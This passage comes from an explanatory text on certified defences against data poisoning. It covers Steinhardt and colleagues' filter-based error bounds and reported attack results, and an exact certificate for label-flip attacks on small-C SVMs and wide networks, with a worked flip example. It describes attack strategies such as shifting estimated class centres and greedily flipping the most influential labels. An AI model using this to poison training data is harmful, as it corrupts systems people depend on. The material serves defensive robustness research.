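This limit follows from the same argument as the earlier bound for capped losses, and it also applies to the loss on the clean points alone. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the w that minimises the limit, which is a convex problem for the hinge loss. The search also produces a concrete attack, which raises the training loss close to the limit on large datasets.

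They first assumed a defender who knew the true centre of each class and removed points far from it. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified error was at most 7% for the digits 1 and 7 and 10% for the images of dogs and fish, and no attack they tried raised either error above 4%. On the IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the many irrelevant features, which make poisoned points easier to hide.

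A more realistic defender has to estimate the centres from poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets against up to 5% poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could weaken the filter by shifting the estimated centres, and the error on the digits rose to 40%. The certificates are approximate because they rely on training loss being close to test loss and on the filter removing few important clean points.

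A capped loss would simplify this certificate by removing the need for a filter. With a cap of 1, the limit becomes the average clean loss plus ε. As before, the defender must add the optimality gap, and the search for the best w and a matching attack is no longer convex.

A newer certificate covers label flips without a cap. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers an SVM whose C is so small that every training point has the same coefficient. The prediction for a test input is then a weighted vote, in which each training example contributes its label times its kernel value with that input. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, starting with the largest contribution, until the total changes sign.

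Suppose the contributions in favour of a prediction are 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, which total 9. Flipping the largest lowers the total by 8, to 1, and flipping the next lowers it by 6, to −5. No single flip can therefore reverse the prediction, but two can. This method finds the exact number of flips needed in polynomial time. It also applies to very wide neural networks, whose training corresponds to that of an SVM with a particular kernel.

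This method works in the range where the hinge loss is linear. If C is small enough, every score stays between −1 and 1 whatever the labels are, and a ramp loss with a cap of 2 gives exactly the same classifier. The certificate comes from the small C, which gives each example the same fixed weight. The SVM can therefore no longer give more weight to examples near the boundary, which may make it less accurate on clean data.
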